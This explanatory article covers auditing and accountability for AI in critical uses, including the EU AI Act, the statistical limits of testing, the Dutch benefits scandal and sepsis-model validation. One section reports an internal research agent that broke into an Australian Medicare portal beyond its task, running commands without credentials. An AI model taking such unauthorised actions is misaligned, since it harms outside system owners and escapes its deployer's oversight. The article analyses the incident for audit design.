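# Auditing AI systems in critical uses and assigning responsibility for their outcomes

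## What audit, auditability and accountability mean

An AI system is auditable when an outsider can check, from evidence, what the system did and whether it met the requirements that applied to it. The people and organisations behind the system are accountable when they must explain its outcomes to someone who can question them, judge them and make them face consequences. Both ideas are older than AI. Auditing grew out of bookkeeping, and political scientists developed the theory of accountability with governments in mind. For AI, they matter most in critical uses, meaning those where failure can severely or irreversibly harm people's safety, liberty, livelihood or rights. Medicine, policing and welfare all include such uses.

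Suppose a hospital runs software that reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and pages a nurse when it estimates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient develops sepsis overnight, no nurse responds to a page, and the patient dies. The model may have scored the patient as low-risk. The score may have been above the supplier's alarm threshold, but someone at the hospital had raised the threshold to reduce false alarms. A laboratory feed may have dropped out, or the supplier's latest update may have changed the unit in which the software reads a blood value. The page may also have gone to a phone that someone had left in a drawer. The case raises the questions of whether anyone can establish which of these happened and who is responsible for it.

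Auditability concerns the first question and accountability the second. These questions are difficult partly because the people who might be at fault work for different organisations. The supplier is the provider, the party that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own work.

### Audit, auditability and assurance

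An audit is a structured, evidence-based check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported judgement. The criteria can be laws, technical standards, internal policies or a supplier's own claims, and they affect both the verdict and the evidence needed to reach it. Suppose a hospital's sepsis-detection software misses a patient one night. If the contract requires the software to catch nine in ten sepsis cases, it can miss one patient and still comply, and an auditor would have to review perhaps a year of patients to find out whether it did. If the contract also requires an alarm whenever a laboratory feed fails, and the feed failed that night without one, a single log entry is enough to show a breach.

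In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add independence to the definition of an audit. But they also describe internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out, and report that outsiders do not find these credible or independent. It seems better to treat independence as a matter of degree.

Auditability means that a system and its organisation provide the records, access and documentation needed for a reliable audit. For the hospital, that would include a log of every score with its time and inputs, the model's version number, a record of who changed the threshold and on whose authority, and a right for some outsider to read all this. Most of this lies outside the model itself, which is why Verma and colleagues also count organisational processes as part of auditability. They include traceability too, meaning the ability to trace an outcome back through recorded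 inputs, model versions, settings and human decisions.

Outsiders can sometimes audit a system that was not designed to be audited. The American news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Without access to the vendor's formula, its reporters compared defendants' scores with what they went on to do, and reported bias against defendants of colour. This method can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but finding out what happened in a single case, such as to one patient on one night, requires a log.

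Assurance is a broader term than audit. It means justified confidence in a claim about a system, and also the activities that produce that confidence, such as audits, tests and certification. The article *Algorithm Auditing* uses the word more narrowly, to mean the process of declaring that a system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. The drawback of the narrower definition is that someone can declare conformity without good evidence, and a certificate issued that way does not justify confidence in the system.

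### How auditability differs from transparency and explainability

Writers on AI often don't distinguish between transparency, explainability and auditability. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and explainability as what makes its workings understandable to people. They define auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable".

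Suppose the sepsis model is a large neural network, and nobody, including its makers, can explain why it gave the dead patient a risk of 0.31. But the hospital has kept everything, so an auditor can load the stored version of the model, feed it the stored readings and get 0.31 again. The settings file shows that someone raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 in March, and it records that person's name. The auditor can then count how many other patients scored between the two thresholds and turned out to have sepsis. The auditor can therefore answer the first question without being able to explain how the network produced its score.

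Now suppose instead that the model is a points table that any nurse could work through on paper, with two points for a fast pulse, three for low blood pressure, and so on. The model is easy to explain, but the software overwrites its readings every hour and the hospital has no copy, so nobody can find out what score the patient had.

Transparency and auditability can likewise exist without each other. A provider might publish its source code and a full description of its training data without revealing which version and threshold a particular hospital was running. Another provider might publish nothing but give an auditor complete access under a confidentiality agreement. *Ethical principles*, from the European research project PANELFIT, allows for the second arrangement. It calls for AI in safety-critical applications to be open to independent auditing, and adds that this need not make business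 models or intellectual property public.

Auditability is not fully separate from transparency and explainability. Verma and colleagues treat both as important contributors to it, and they list the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing AI. How much opacity hinders an auditor depends on the criterion. An auditor can check "catches nine in ten cases" by counting. "Does not treat patients differently because of their ethnicity" is harder to check, because a network can infer ethnicity from other data even when no field records it, and stored inputs and outputs may not show what drove the score.

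### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

The word "accountability" is sometimes used loosely, as a term of praise. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review which found that almost half of the papers it covered used the term without defining it. Most AI researchers now borrow their definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). Bovens wanted to know whether European Union institutions suffered from accountability deficits, so he needed a concept narrow enough to check against facts. He defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

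The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes the account. Bovens's examples are a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. The forum need not be the actor's boss, since a court can try an official to whom it never delegated any power. For the hospital, the forum might be its own board, a medical regulator, a coroner or a judge hearing the family's claim.

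Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 67 articles on AI accountability and divide the process into three phases: information, discussion and consequences. In the first, the hospital and the supplier tell the forum what happened, which they can do only if the evidence exists. In the second, the forum questions them. An investigator can read in a log that the threshold went from 0.30 to 0.40, but has to question people to learn that the ward was short of nurses and that the supplier's trainer had recommended the change over the phone. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) points out that research on AI tends to neglect this second phase. Even the paper's model case, an outside audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics, skipped it. The auditors asked for information, judged it among themselves and announced the result.

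Theorists disagree most about the third phase, in which the actor may face consequences. Some consider reporting, justifying and debating sufficient. Bovens insists on possible consequences because without them the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences need only be possible, so a forum that hears the account and approves still counts. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries are good at getting redress although they cannot formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward. Kun is blunter: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun illustrates this with clause 61 of Magna Carta (1215), under which English barons elected twenty-five of their number as a forum for the king. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by military force.

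Consequences can come from someone other than the forum that did the questioning. Bovens notes that national audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and parliament supplies the pressure. AI auditors will often be in the same position. An auditor who finds that the hospital's threshold was reckless has provided information and a judgement, but if no board, regulator or court is obliged or inclined to act on the report, the hospital is still not accountable for the death in any strong sense.

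Publication alone does not fill the gap either, because it is addressed to nobody in particular. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on the AI scholar Maranke Wieringa, contrast transparency, which is passive ("see for yourself how it works"), with accountability, where the actor gives an explanation ("let me tell you how it works, and why").

An accountability arrangement must specify four things, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) identifies as who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. An organisation or lawmaker has an accountability governance process when it specifies these in writing, adds records, reviews and redress, and enforces the result. Under Wieringa's adaptation of Bovens to AI, the first two are harder to specify than they look, because a system has several actors (developers, managers, users) and each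 may owe an account for the whole system or only for part of it, such as the code.

### Responsibility and liability

Responsibility is a person's or organisation's duty regarding an outcome, together with the ability to influence it. It exists before anything goes wrong and whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. For example, the clinician who sets the alarm threshold is responsible for setting it sensibly even if no one reviews the decision.

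Cooper and colleagues observe that an accountability arrangement may designate actors who did not directly cause the harm, because they can afford to compensate victims, can explain what happened, or are at the top of the hierarchy. A hospital's chief executive may have to account to a regulator for a threshold they had never heard of. Conversely, an engineer who made the fatal change sometimes does not have to answer to anyone. Philosophers and lawyers debate whether AI produces responsibility gaps, which are harmful outcomes for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

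Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished for harm. It is one possible consequence of giving an account of what happened, but it can also arise without one. If the supplier's insurer pays the family under a confidential settlement, a liability has been met without anyone explaining what happened. If the hospital's managers resign after a public inquiry questions them for a week, they have been held to account, even if no court finds them liable.

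### Where the pairing of auditability and accountability comes from

The two ideas entered AI policy together in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group appointed by the Commission wrote after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. Accountability is the last of the guidelines' seven requirements. It calls for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems and their outcomes. In a line later writers often quote, auditability "plays a key role therein, especially in critical applications". The requirement also calls for adequate redress. The guidelines were not binding. In July 2020 the group published a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves. The checklist is useful preparation for an audit, but completing it does not make a company answer to an outside body.

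*Accountability in AI*, teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Answerability determines who must justify a decision that an AI system made or supported, and auditability determines how they can be held to account, through records kept from data collection to the system's retirement.

Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "responsible AI system" in *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) define it as a system that provides auditability and accountability at every stage from first design to daily use, in line with its specifications and the rules of the field where it is used. In their account, auditability comes before deployment and leads to certification,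 while accountability comes afterwards through continuous monitoring and establishes liability for decisions based on the system's output.

This is a tidy engineering plan, but it differs from Bovens's account in important ways. It includes no forum, and monitoring a system does not by itself give an account to anyone. It also ties accountability to liability, which leaves out the resignations and public criticism that Bovens counts as consequences. The division by time is questionable too. In the sepsis case, the most important audit takes place after the death, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues themselves require a new audit when a system is redesigned after an incident. The Alan Turing Institute recognises accountability both before and after deployment, but gives priority to accountability before deployment. Record-keeping does have to start early, because readings can't be logged after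 the fact.

### Whether an AI system could be the accountable actor

Researchers have not settled whether an AI system can itself be held accountable for what it does, as the phrase "responsible AI system" may suggest. Nguyen and colleagues found that the literature includes "algorithmic actors", alongside individuals and organisations, among the entities that might be held accountable. They also note the continuing debate over whether something without self-awareness can be.

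Kun at first writes as though an AI itself could be held accountable, objecting that people cannot question today's AI, discuss things with it or sanction it. But in the working mechanism Kun describes, the forum can "pose questions about the AI to a responsible party", and it rewards or punishes that party, while the AI is updated. Kun also draws on the robot-ethics researcher Kate Darling's comparison with how societies have dealt with animals and their owners. In practice, then, Kun mostly makes a human or company accountable for the AI.

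Going through the phases shows what an AI system would lack. A sepsis model returns a number and cannot explain it. A chatbot appears to do better because it can keep answering questions, but a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the output. Kun worries about outright deception here, citing fake videos and bots that pose as people and misstate who they are and what they are doing. Those examples seem to implicate the people who deploy the bots at least as much as the bots themselves.

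The larger gap is in the consequences. A provider can retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off, and Kun is right that accountability is meant to improve future behaviour. But Bovens expects it to do so partly because officials foresee a bad judgement and adjust their conduct beforehand. The sepsis model does not foresee being judged. It also has no money to compensate the family and no licence or career to lose, so retraining it is more like repairing a pump than disciplining a nurse. A more capable system that behaved better because it anticipated retraining would meet part of the condition, but it still couldn't pay compensation unless a legislature gave it property. The Alan Turing Institute argues from moral status instead, saying that statistical models are not responsible "in the same morally relevant sense" as people, so humans must be answerable for every stage.

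Caution is also practical because people use computers as scapegoats, blaming them as if they were moral actors. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made this point in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, return to it. If the hospital could name its software as the accountable party, an inquiry might end at "the algorithm missed it" without anyone asking about the threshold.

Kun describes a real case with the same structure. The school district of Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings in decisions about dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers sued, and the district had to answer in court for decisions it could not explain. The teachers won about a decade after the algorithm was introduced, and the district stopped using it.

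## What makes a use of AI critical, and why testing alone falls short there

People judge how critical a use of AI is by how severe and irreversible the harm could be, how many people the system affects, whether they can opt out, and whether they can see an error when it happens. The table compares four uses on these features: the hospital's sepsis alarm (a medical device), software that balances supply and demand on a power grid, a model that helps a welfare office decide on benefits, and a streaming service's film recommender.

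| | Sepsis alarm | Power grid | Benefits decision | Film recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst likely harm | Death | Deaths, huge losses | Debt, loss of a home | A dull evening |
| Reversible? | No | Power returns, the dead do not | Partly | Yes |
| People exposed | Every patient on the ward | A whole region | Every claimant | Perhaps tens of millions |
| Can they opt out? | Hardly, once very ill | Only with their own generator | No, only the state pays | Yes |
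| Can they see an error? | No | They see the blackout, but not its cause | They see the refusal, but often not the reason | No, they never see the films it left out |

Severity and irreversibility determine whether a use is critical. The other features affect how much checking a critical use needs and who has to do it, so adding up a score for each feature would be a mistake. The film recommender has more users than the sepsis alarm, and its errors are just as hard to see, but few people would want an outside auditor for it. When victims can see an error, some of them will complain, which provides a crude form of monitoring. A patient whose alarm never sounded cannot complain about it, so someone else has to look for these errors.

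The number of people affected matters partly because software repeats its mistakes. A faulty model can misread the same entry in every file, not just in one as a tired clerk might. On a power grid, one failure can also cause another. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn of cascading outages and physical harm if AI agents fail in infrastructure such as power grids.

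Whether an AI system is critical depends on what it is used for, not on the technique. The code that ranks films could also rank videos for a depressed teenager, where an error could do much more damage.

### How EU law lists high-risk uses

If regulators applied these features case by case, a company might not know before selling a product which rules it had to meet. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, relies mainly on lists. A system can be "high-risk" under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or is such a product itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and policing.

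The lists and the features lead to the same classification of the four examples. The sepsis alarm would normally qualify as a medical device. Annex III includes safety components in electricity supply, and systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits. It does not list film recommenders.

When the Commission wants to add a use to Annex III, it must consider the criteria in *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. These include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can reasonably opt out and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Article 7 has no separate criterion for errors that victims cannot see. The closest is an imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, which can come from a difference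 in knowledge. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether existing law already provides redress. It can add uses only within Annex III's eight areas, so regulating a dangerous use outside them as high-risk would require new legislation.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

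In the European Parliament, 423 members voted for the changes, 57 voted against and 174 abstained (*AI Act*, 2026, press release). Some critics wanted bigger changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only gained time.

For auditors, the treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. This gives providers a reason not to change old designs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but until then a welfare office could run an existing model that does not meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Until the requirements apply, an auditor has to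 take criteria from elsewhere, such as data protection law or the supplier's contract.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

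(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which means that testers who use this method will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

For modest requirements, the bound is easy to meet. If the hospital's contract requires the software to catch nine in ten sepsis cases, catching all of 29 sepsis patients in a row would be enough. But if the hospital also wants to know that the software fails to send a page fewer than 1 in 10,000 times when a score is above the threshold, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one trial fails.

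A computer can run 30,000 stored cases overnight, but someone has to collect them first. If only 2% of admissions produce a score above the threshold, collecting 30,000 cases above it would take about 1.5 million admissions. Made-up cases are easier to get, but they are evidence about real patients only if they resemble real cases.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a welfare office that makes two million decisions a year could make 200 wrong ones. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and Al-Refai and colleagues note that errors can accumulate and that some actions are irreversible. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that makes the whole task fail, a twenty-step task has about a 1 in 500 chance of failing.

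### When conditions or the model change

The 3/n bound applies only if the test cases have the same mix as the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose the hospital tested its software only on adults, but 2% of its patients are children, and the software fails on half of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 1%, a hundred times the bound of 1 in 10,000, and more tests on adults would not reveal it.

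The trials may also be less independent than they look. A tester could get 30,000 trials from 300 patients by taking 100 hourly readings from each. But if something about a patient makes the software fail at two in the morning, it will probably fail again at three. The 30,000 readings may then provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which gives a bound of 1% on the failure rate.

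Conditions can also change after the test. The laboratory may buy a new analyser, or a new illness may change the typical patient. Updates cause a similar problem, because the 30,000 trials tested the old version. A provider that updates its model every month would need another 30,000 trials each month, unless it could show that the update had not changed the tested behaviour. This is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining can change nearly all of its internal numbers.

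Auditors therefore also examine how a system is designed and how its owners manage changes and monitor it in use. In the design, they can look for an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions under which the system should work. Al-Refai and colleagues point to a safety standard, ISO 21448, under which a system should detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. For the sepsis software, the conditions might be adult patients, approved analysers and working laboratory feeds. If a feed fails, the software should stop scoring and alert a nurse. An auditor can check this by reading the code and unplugging a feed, which takes far fewer than 30,000 trials.

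An audit of the process would establish who can change the threshold and whether anyone has to repeat the tests after an update. Monitoring continues the testing during daily use, under the conditions in which the system actually has to work. The hospital will eventually get its 30,000 trials this way, but any failures among them will affect real patients, so monitoring can't replace testing beforehand.

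This other evidence also has weaknesses. It rarely yields a number like 3/n, and a provider's records of how it built a model can be perfect even when the model is bad.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Testing also assumes that someone has defined failure correctly. The Dutch tax authority's fraud checks show how badly that assumption can go wrong.

The Dutch state reimburses working parents for part of their childcare costs. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority, which pays this benefit, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. Under its all-or-nothing rule, parents who had missed a signature or could not prove they had paid a small part of their own share could lose the benefit for the whole year. The country's highest administrative court accepted this rule until October 2019. Officials also labelled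 many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan, and some families lost their homes.

From 2013 the tax authority used an algorithm, called the risk classification model, to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held data it did not need on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

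The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and it has since recognised well over 30,000 as victims. It offered each of them at least €30,000. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

The records lacked the reasons for decisions. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, found that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications knew only that the model had flagged an application as suspicious, not why. Many parents never learned which document was missing or why an official had labelled them fraudulent, and some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. It is also hard to tell how much of the harm the model caused, because the accusations began years before it existed and officials also pursued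 the clients of entire childminding agencies at once.

More testing would probably not have prevented this. The obvious test would have been to compare the model's scores with officials' past decisions. Those decisions followed the all-or-nothing rule, so flagging a parent with a missing signature would have counted as a success. Even 30,000 trials without an error would have shown only that the model agreed with the officials. An auditor who examined the design and the process would have found nationality among the inputs, and could have asked how officials were supposed to review a score without knowing the reason for it.

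### An agent that reached a system nobody had assigned to it

In all of these cases, someone chose to use AI for a particular purpose. But general-purpose agents browse the web and use software to carry out a task, so knowing the purpose may not be enough to tell which systems the AI will affect.

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI used an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal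 program files and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

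The harm appears to have been small, so the case barely qualifies as critical on severity alone. The portal holds statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. But Australians did not know about the experiment and so could not opt out, and the breach went unnoticed for weeks. An agent that can break into a statistics server might also break into a more dangerous system.

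A list of uses like Annex III would not have helped much here, because its entries mostly depend on what a system is "intended to be used" for, and they do not include research into medicine spending. The 3/n bound is also difficult to apply, because the tester cannot draw trials that match the conditions of use if the agent chooses those conditions as it works.

Treating every agent with internet access as critical would put the same burden on an agent that books restaurants, so it seems better to judge an agent by what it can reach and do, including what it could reach by breaking a rule. Its deployer could then lower the stakes by restricting its access, and an auditor could test the restrictions. The owners of other systems would still depend on the deployer. Services Australia, for example, had neither built the agent nor chosen to use it, and it began investigating only after it found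 OpenAI's email.

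## What an audit does, step by step

An auditor first decides what to examine and which criteria to apply, then tests the system, judges the results, reports them and checks whether anyone has fixed the faults. A mistake in an early step can make the later work worthless, even if that work is careful.

### From purpose to follow-up

An audit starts with a purpose, which determines what the auditor has to examine. After the death on the ward, the family wants to know what happened that night, while the hospital's board wants to know whether to keep the software. The auditor then chooses the unit to audit, which can be the model that produces the score, the whole product (including the threshold, the laboratory feeds and the pager), or the organisation that runs it. If the page went to a phone in a drawer, an auditor who checks only the model will find nothing wrong. Whoever commissions the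 audit may prefer a narrow unit for this reason.

The next step is to set the criteria. "Detects sepsis reliably" is too vague, because two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. "Catches nine in ten sepsis cases" is better, but it doesn't define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 5,832 cases under the definition that researchers use most often and 2,366 under one based on US rules for reporting hospital quality. The criteria should be in writing before testing begins, so that an auditor can't choose a definition to produce a particular verdict.

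The test plan has to specify what the auditor will count, because two correct counts of false alerts can differ widely, and a supplier would rather advertise the lower one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a model from the American software company Epic that gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. When they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest relevant score, they found 6 false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

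Evidence comes from documents, data, logs and interviews, and any of these can mislead. The hospital's policy may require two signatures to change a threshold. The log may show that the change came from a single user account, and a nurse may mention that the whole ward knows that account's password. Auditors' access also varies greatly, from published documents to the model's internal numbers.

The auditor then compares the evidence with each criterion. A serious failure on one criterion still counts when the results on the others are good, and finding no failures does not prove that there are none. If the evidence is too limited to decide whether the system meets a criterion, the auditor should say so.

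Before publishing, the auditor shows the audited party a draft so that party can correct factual errors. The supplier might point out that the auditor tested version 4.1 when the hospital runs 4.2. This step goes wrong when the two sides start negotiating over the verdict. The auditor can guard against this by accepting only corrections that come with evidence and printing any remaining objections next to the findings.

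Most people will read only the report's summary, so a caveat on page 40 will not stop a sales brochure from calling the software "independently audited". The last step is follow-up: each fault gets an owner and a deadline, and the auditor tests again after the repair. If the auditor's contract ends with the report, the auditor cannot do this, and the hospital has written proof that it knew about a fault but nobody checking whether it acted.

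### A five-stage audit inside a company

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues propose an audit that a company can carry out on its own product before launch. Most of the team worked at Google. They argue that outside auditors tend to arrive after a product has harmed people and can often see only its outputs. Their method has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates these stages with two invented projects, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

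During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could hurt, but they barely examine the product itself. They write an ethical review and an assessment of its social impact. The booth might annoy or exclude some customers, while the screening tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family.

During mapping, the auditors find out who built which part and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail so that the team can deal with the worst first. The interviews can reveal choices that the performance figures don't show. For example, someone had to decide whether missed cases or false alarms were worse, and Raji and colleagues point out that this is a question about values.

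Artifact collection means gathering the documents that ought to exist. They include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and performance, and a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from and what is in it. The booth's datasheet shows that only 22% of the faces belong to people over 46. Documents are often scattered across teams or missing. The auditors may make the product team write the missing ones, or write them themselves. This helps the next audit, but a document written afterward is weak evidence of what the team knew at the time.

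In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, and they rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The booth could go ahead if it were retrained on more varied faces and customers had to switch on the smile trigger themselves. The company might pause or cancel the screening tool.

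Doing the interviews and paperwork before the tests is sensible because the auditors then know where to look. But both projects are invented, so they can't show whether a real company would cancel a profitable product on its auditors' advice. The auditors also judge the system by the company's own principles, which can be vague. Raji and colleagues ask how similar a model's performance must be across groups for it to pass, but they don't answer. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, a problem that remains when a company pays an outside firm.

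### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

The photo booth has one purpose, which the auditors can examine before launch. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may have thousands of purposes, most of them unknown to its provider. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three layers of audit. A governance audit examines the provider's organisation. A model audit examines the model after its initial training but before its release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

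The results of each audit help auditors decide what to examine in the others. For example, a model audit might find that a language model invents more details when it summarises long documents. If a hospital wanted to use that model to write discharge letters, the application audit could then concentrate on patients with long records. If that audit found invented drug doses, the provider's next governance audit could check whether hospitals had a way to report such errors and whether anyone read the reports.

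The timing of the model audit now looks like a weakness. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, so an audit just before a public release could have come too late. Mökander and colleagues also leave aside who should do the auditing and how to make sure anyone acts on the results.

### Why checks of process and tests of technology need each other

Governance audits mostly check processes, such as who approves a change and what happens after a complaint, while model audits mostly test the technology. In the hospital, a process check could reveal that someone raised the alarm threshold in March without approval, but not whether this hurt anyone, because approval forms do not record patient outcomes. A test on this year's patients could reveal that the software catches fewer sepsis cases than last year, but an auditor who saw only the test results might blame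 the model and recommend retraining it. Someone with both sets of results could see that the additional misses began in March, and that the hospital needs to restore the old threshold and control who can change it.

Good test results can also be misleading in ways that more testing would not reveal. If a developer ran twenty tests and published the best one, an auditor who repeated that test might well get the same result, and would have to check the developer's records to find the other nineteen. But good records aren't enough either, because a committee can keep thorough minutes and still approve a model that hardly works if nobody asks for a test on the hospital's own patients.

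### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a claim about a system is true, with evidence for each step. Safety engineers use assurance cases for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. They help auditors narrow a disagreement about the whole system to one particular step in the argument.

Suppose the sepsis software's supplier claims that a nurse responds in time for at least nine in ten adult ward patients who develop sepsis. It might argue for this in three steps:

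| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 95% of sepsis cases, the score passes the threshold at least an hour before onset | 400 past cases from another hospital | This hospital's patients may be sicker |
| The software sends a page in 99% of those cases | One month of server logs | No laboratory feed failed that month |
| A nurse responds to 96% of pages within 15 minutes | Pager records | The records cover only day shifts |

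Multiplying the three figures gives 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96, or just over 0.90, so the claim seems to hold. The auditor then obtains the records for night shifts and finds that nurses responded in time to only 85% of pages. The product for nights is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.80, so the claim fails at night even if the model performs as stated.

The auditor can also accept a figure but dispute what the supplier infers from it. The 96% covers all pages, most of which may be false alarms. If nurses respond more slowly to patients who turn out to have sepsis, perhaps because those patients are on the busiest wards, the supplier has multiplied by the wrong number.

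An assurance case can be one-sided because its author usually wants it to succeed. The supplier's argument goes only as far as the nurse's response and doesn't cover whether the patient then gets antibiotics. An auditor therefore has to look for missing steps as well as weak ones.

### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

An independent test can greatly change the assessment of a model, as it did for Epic's first sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test on patients outside the group the developer used. The sample covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

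Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, a prevalence of 6.6%. As NEJM Journal Watch reports, the model missed 67% of these cases, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it caught, was 33%. It raised an alert in nearly 7,000 stays. The other figures follow from these, after some rounding:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 840 | 6,100 | 6,940 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,800 | 31,510 |
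| Total | 2,550 | 35,900 | 38,450 |

The model gave a false alarm in 6,100 of the 35,900 stays without sepsis, or 17%. Its specificity, the share of those stays with no alert, was therefore 83%.

A false-alarm rate of 17% may not sound terrible. But there were about 14 stays without sepsis for every stay with it, so even a modest rate produced far more false alerts than true ones. The chance that an alert was true is

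sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

which comes to 0.33 × 0.066 / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), or about 12%. Catching more cases would not have solved the problem. With a sensitivity of 100% and the same false-alarm rate, about seven in ten alerts would still have been false. For half of the alerts to be true at the actual sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have had to fall from 17% to about 2.3%.

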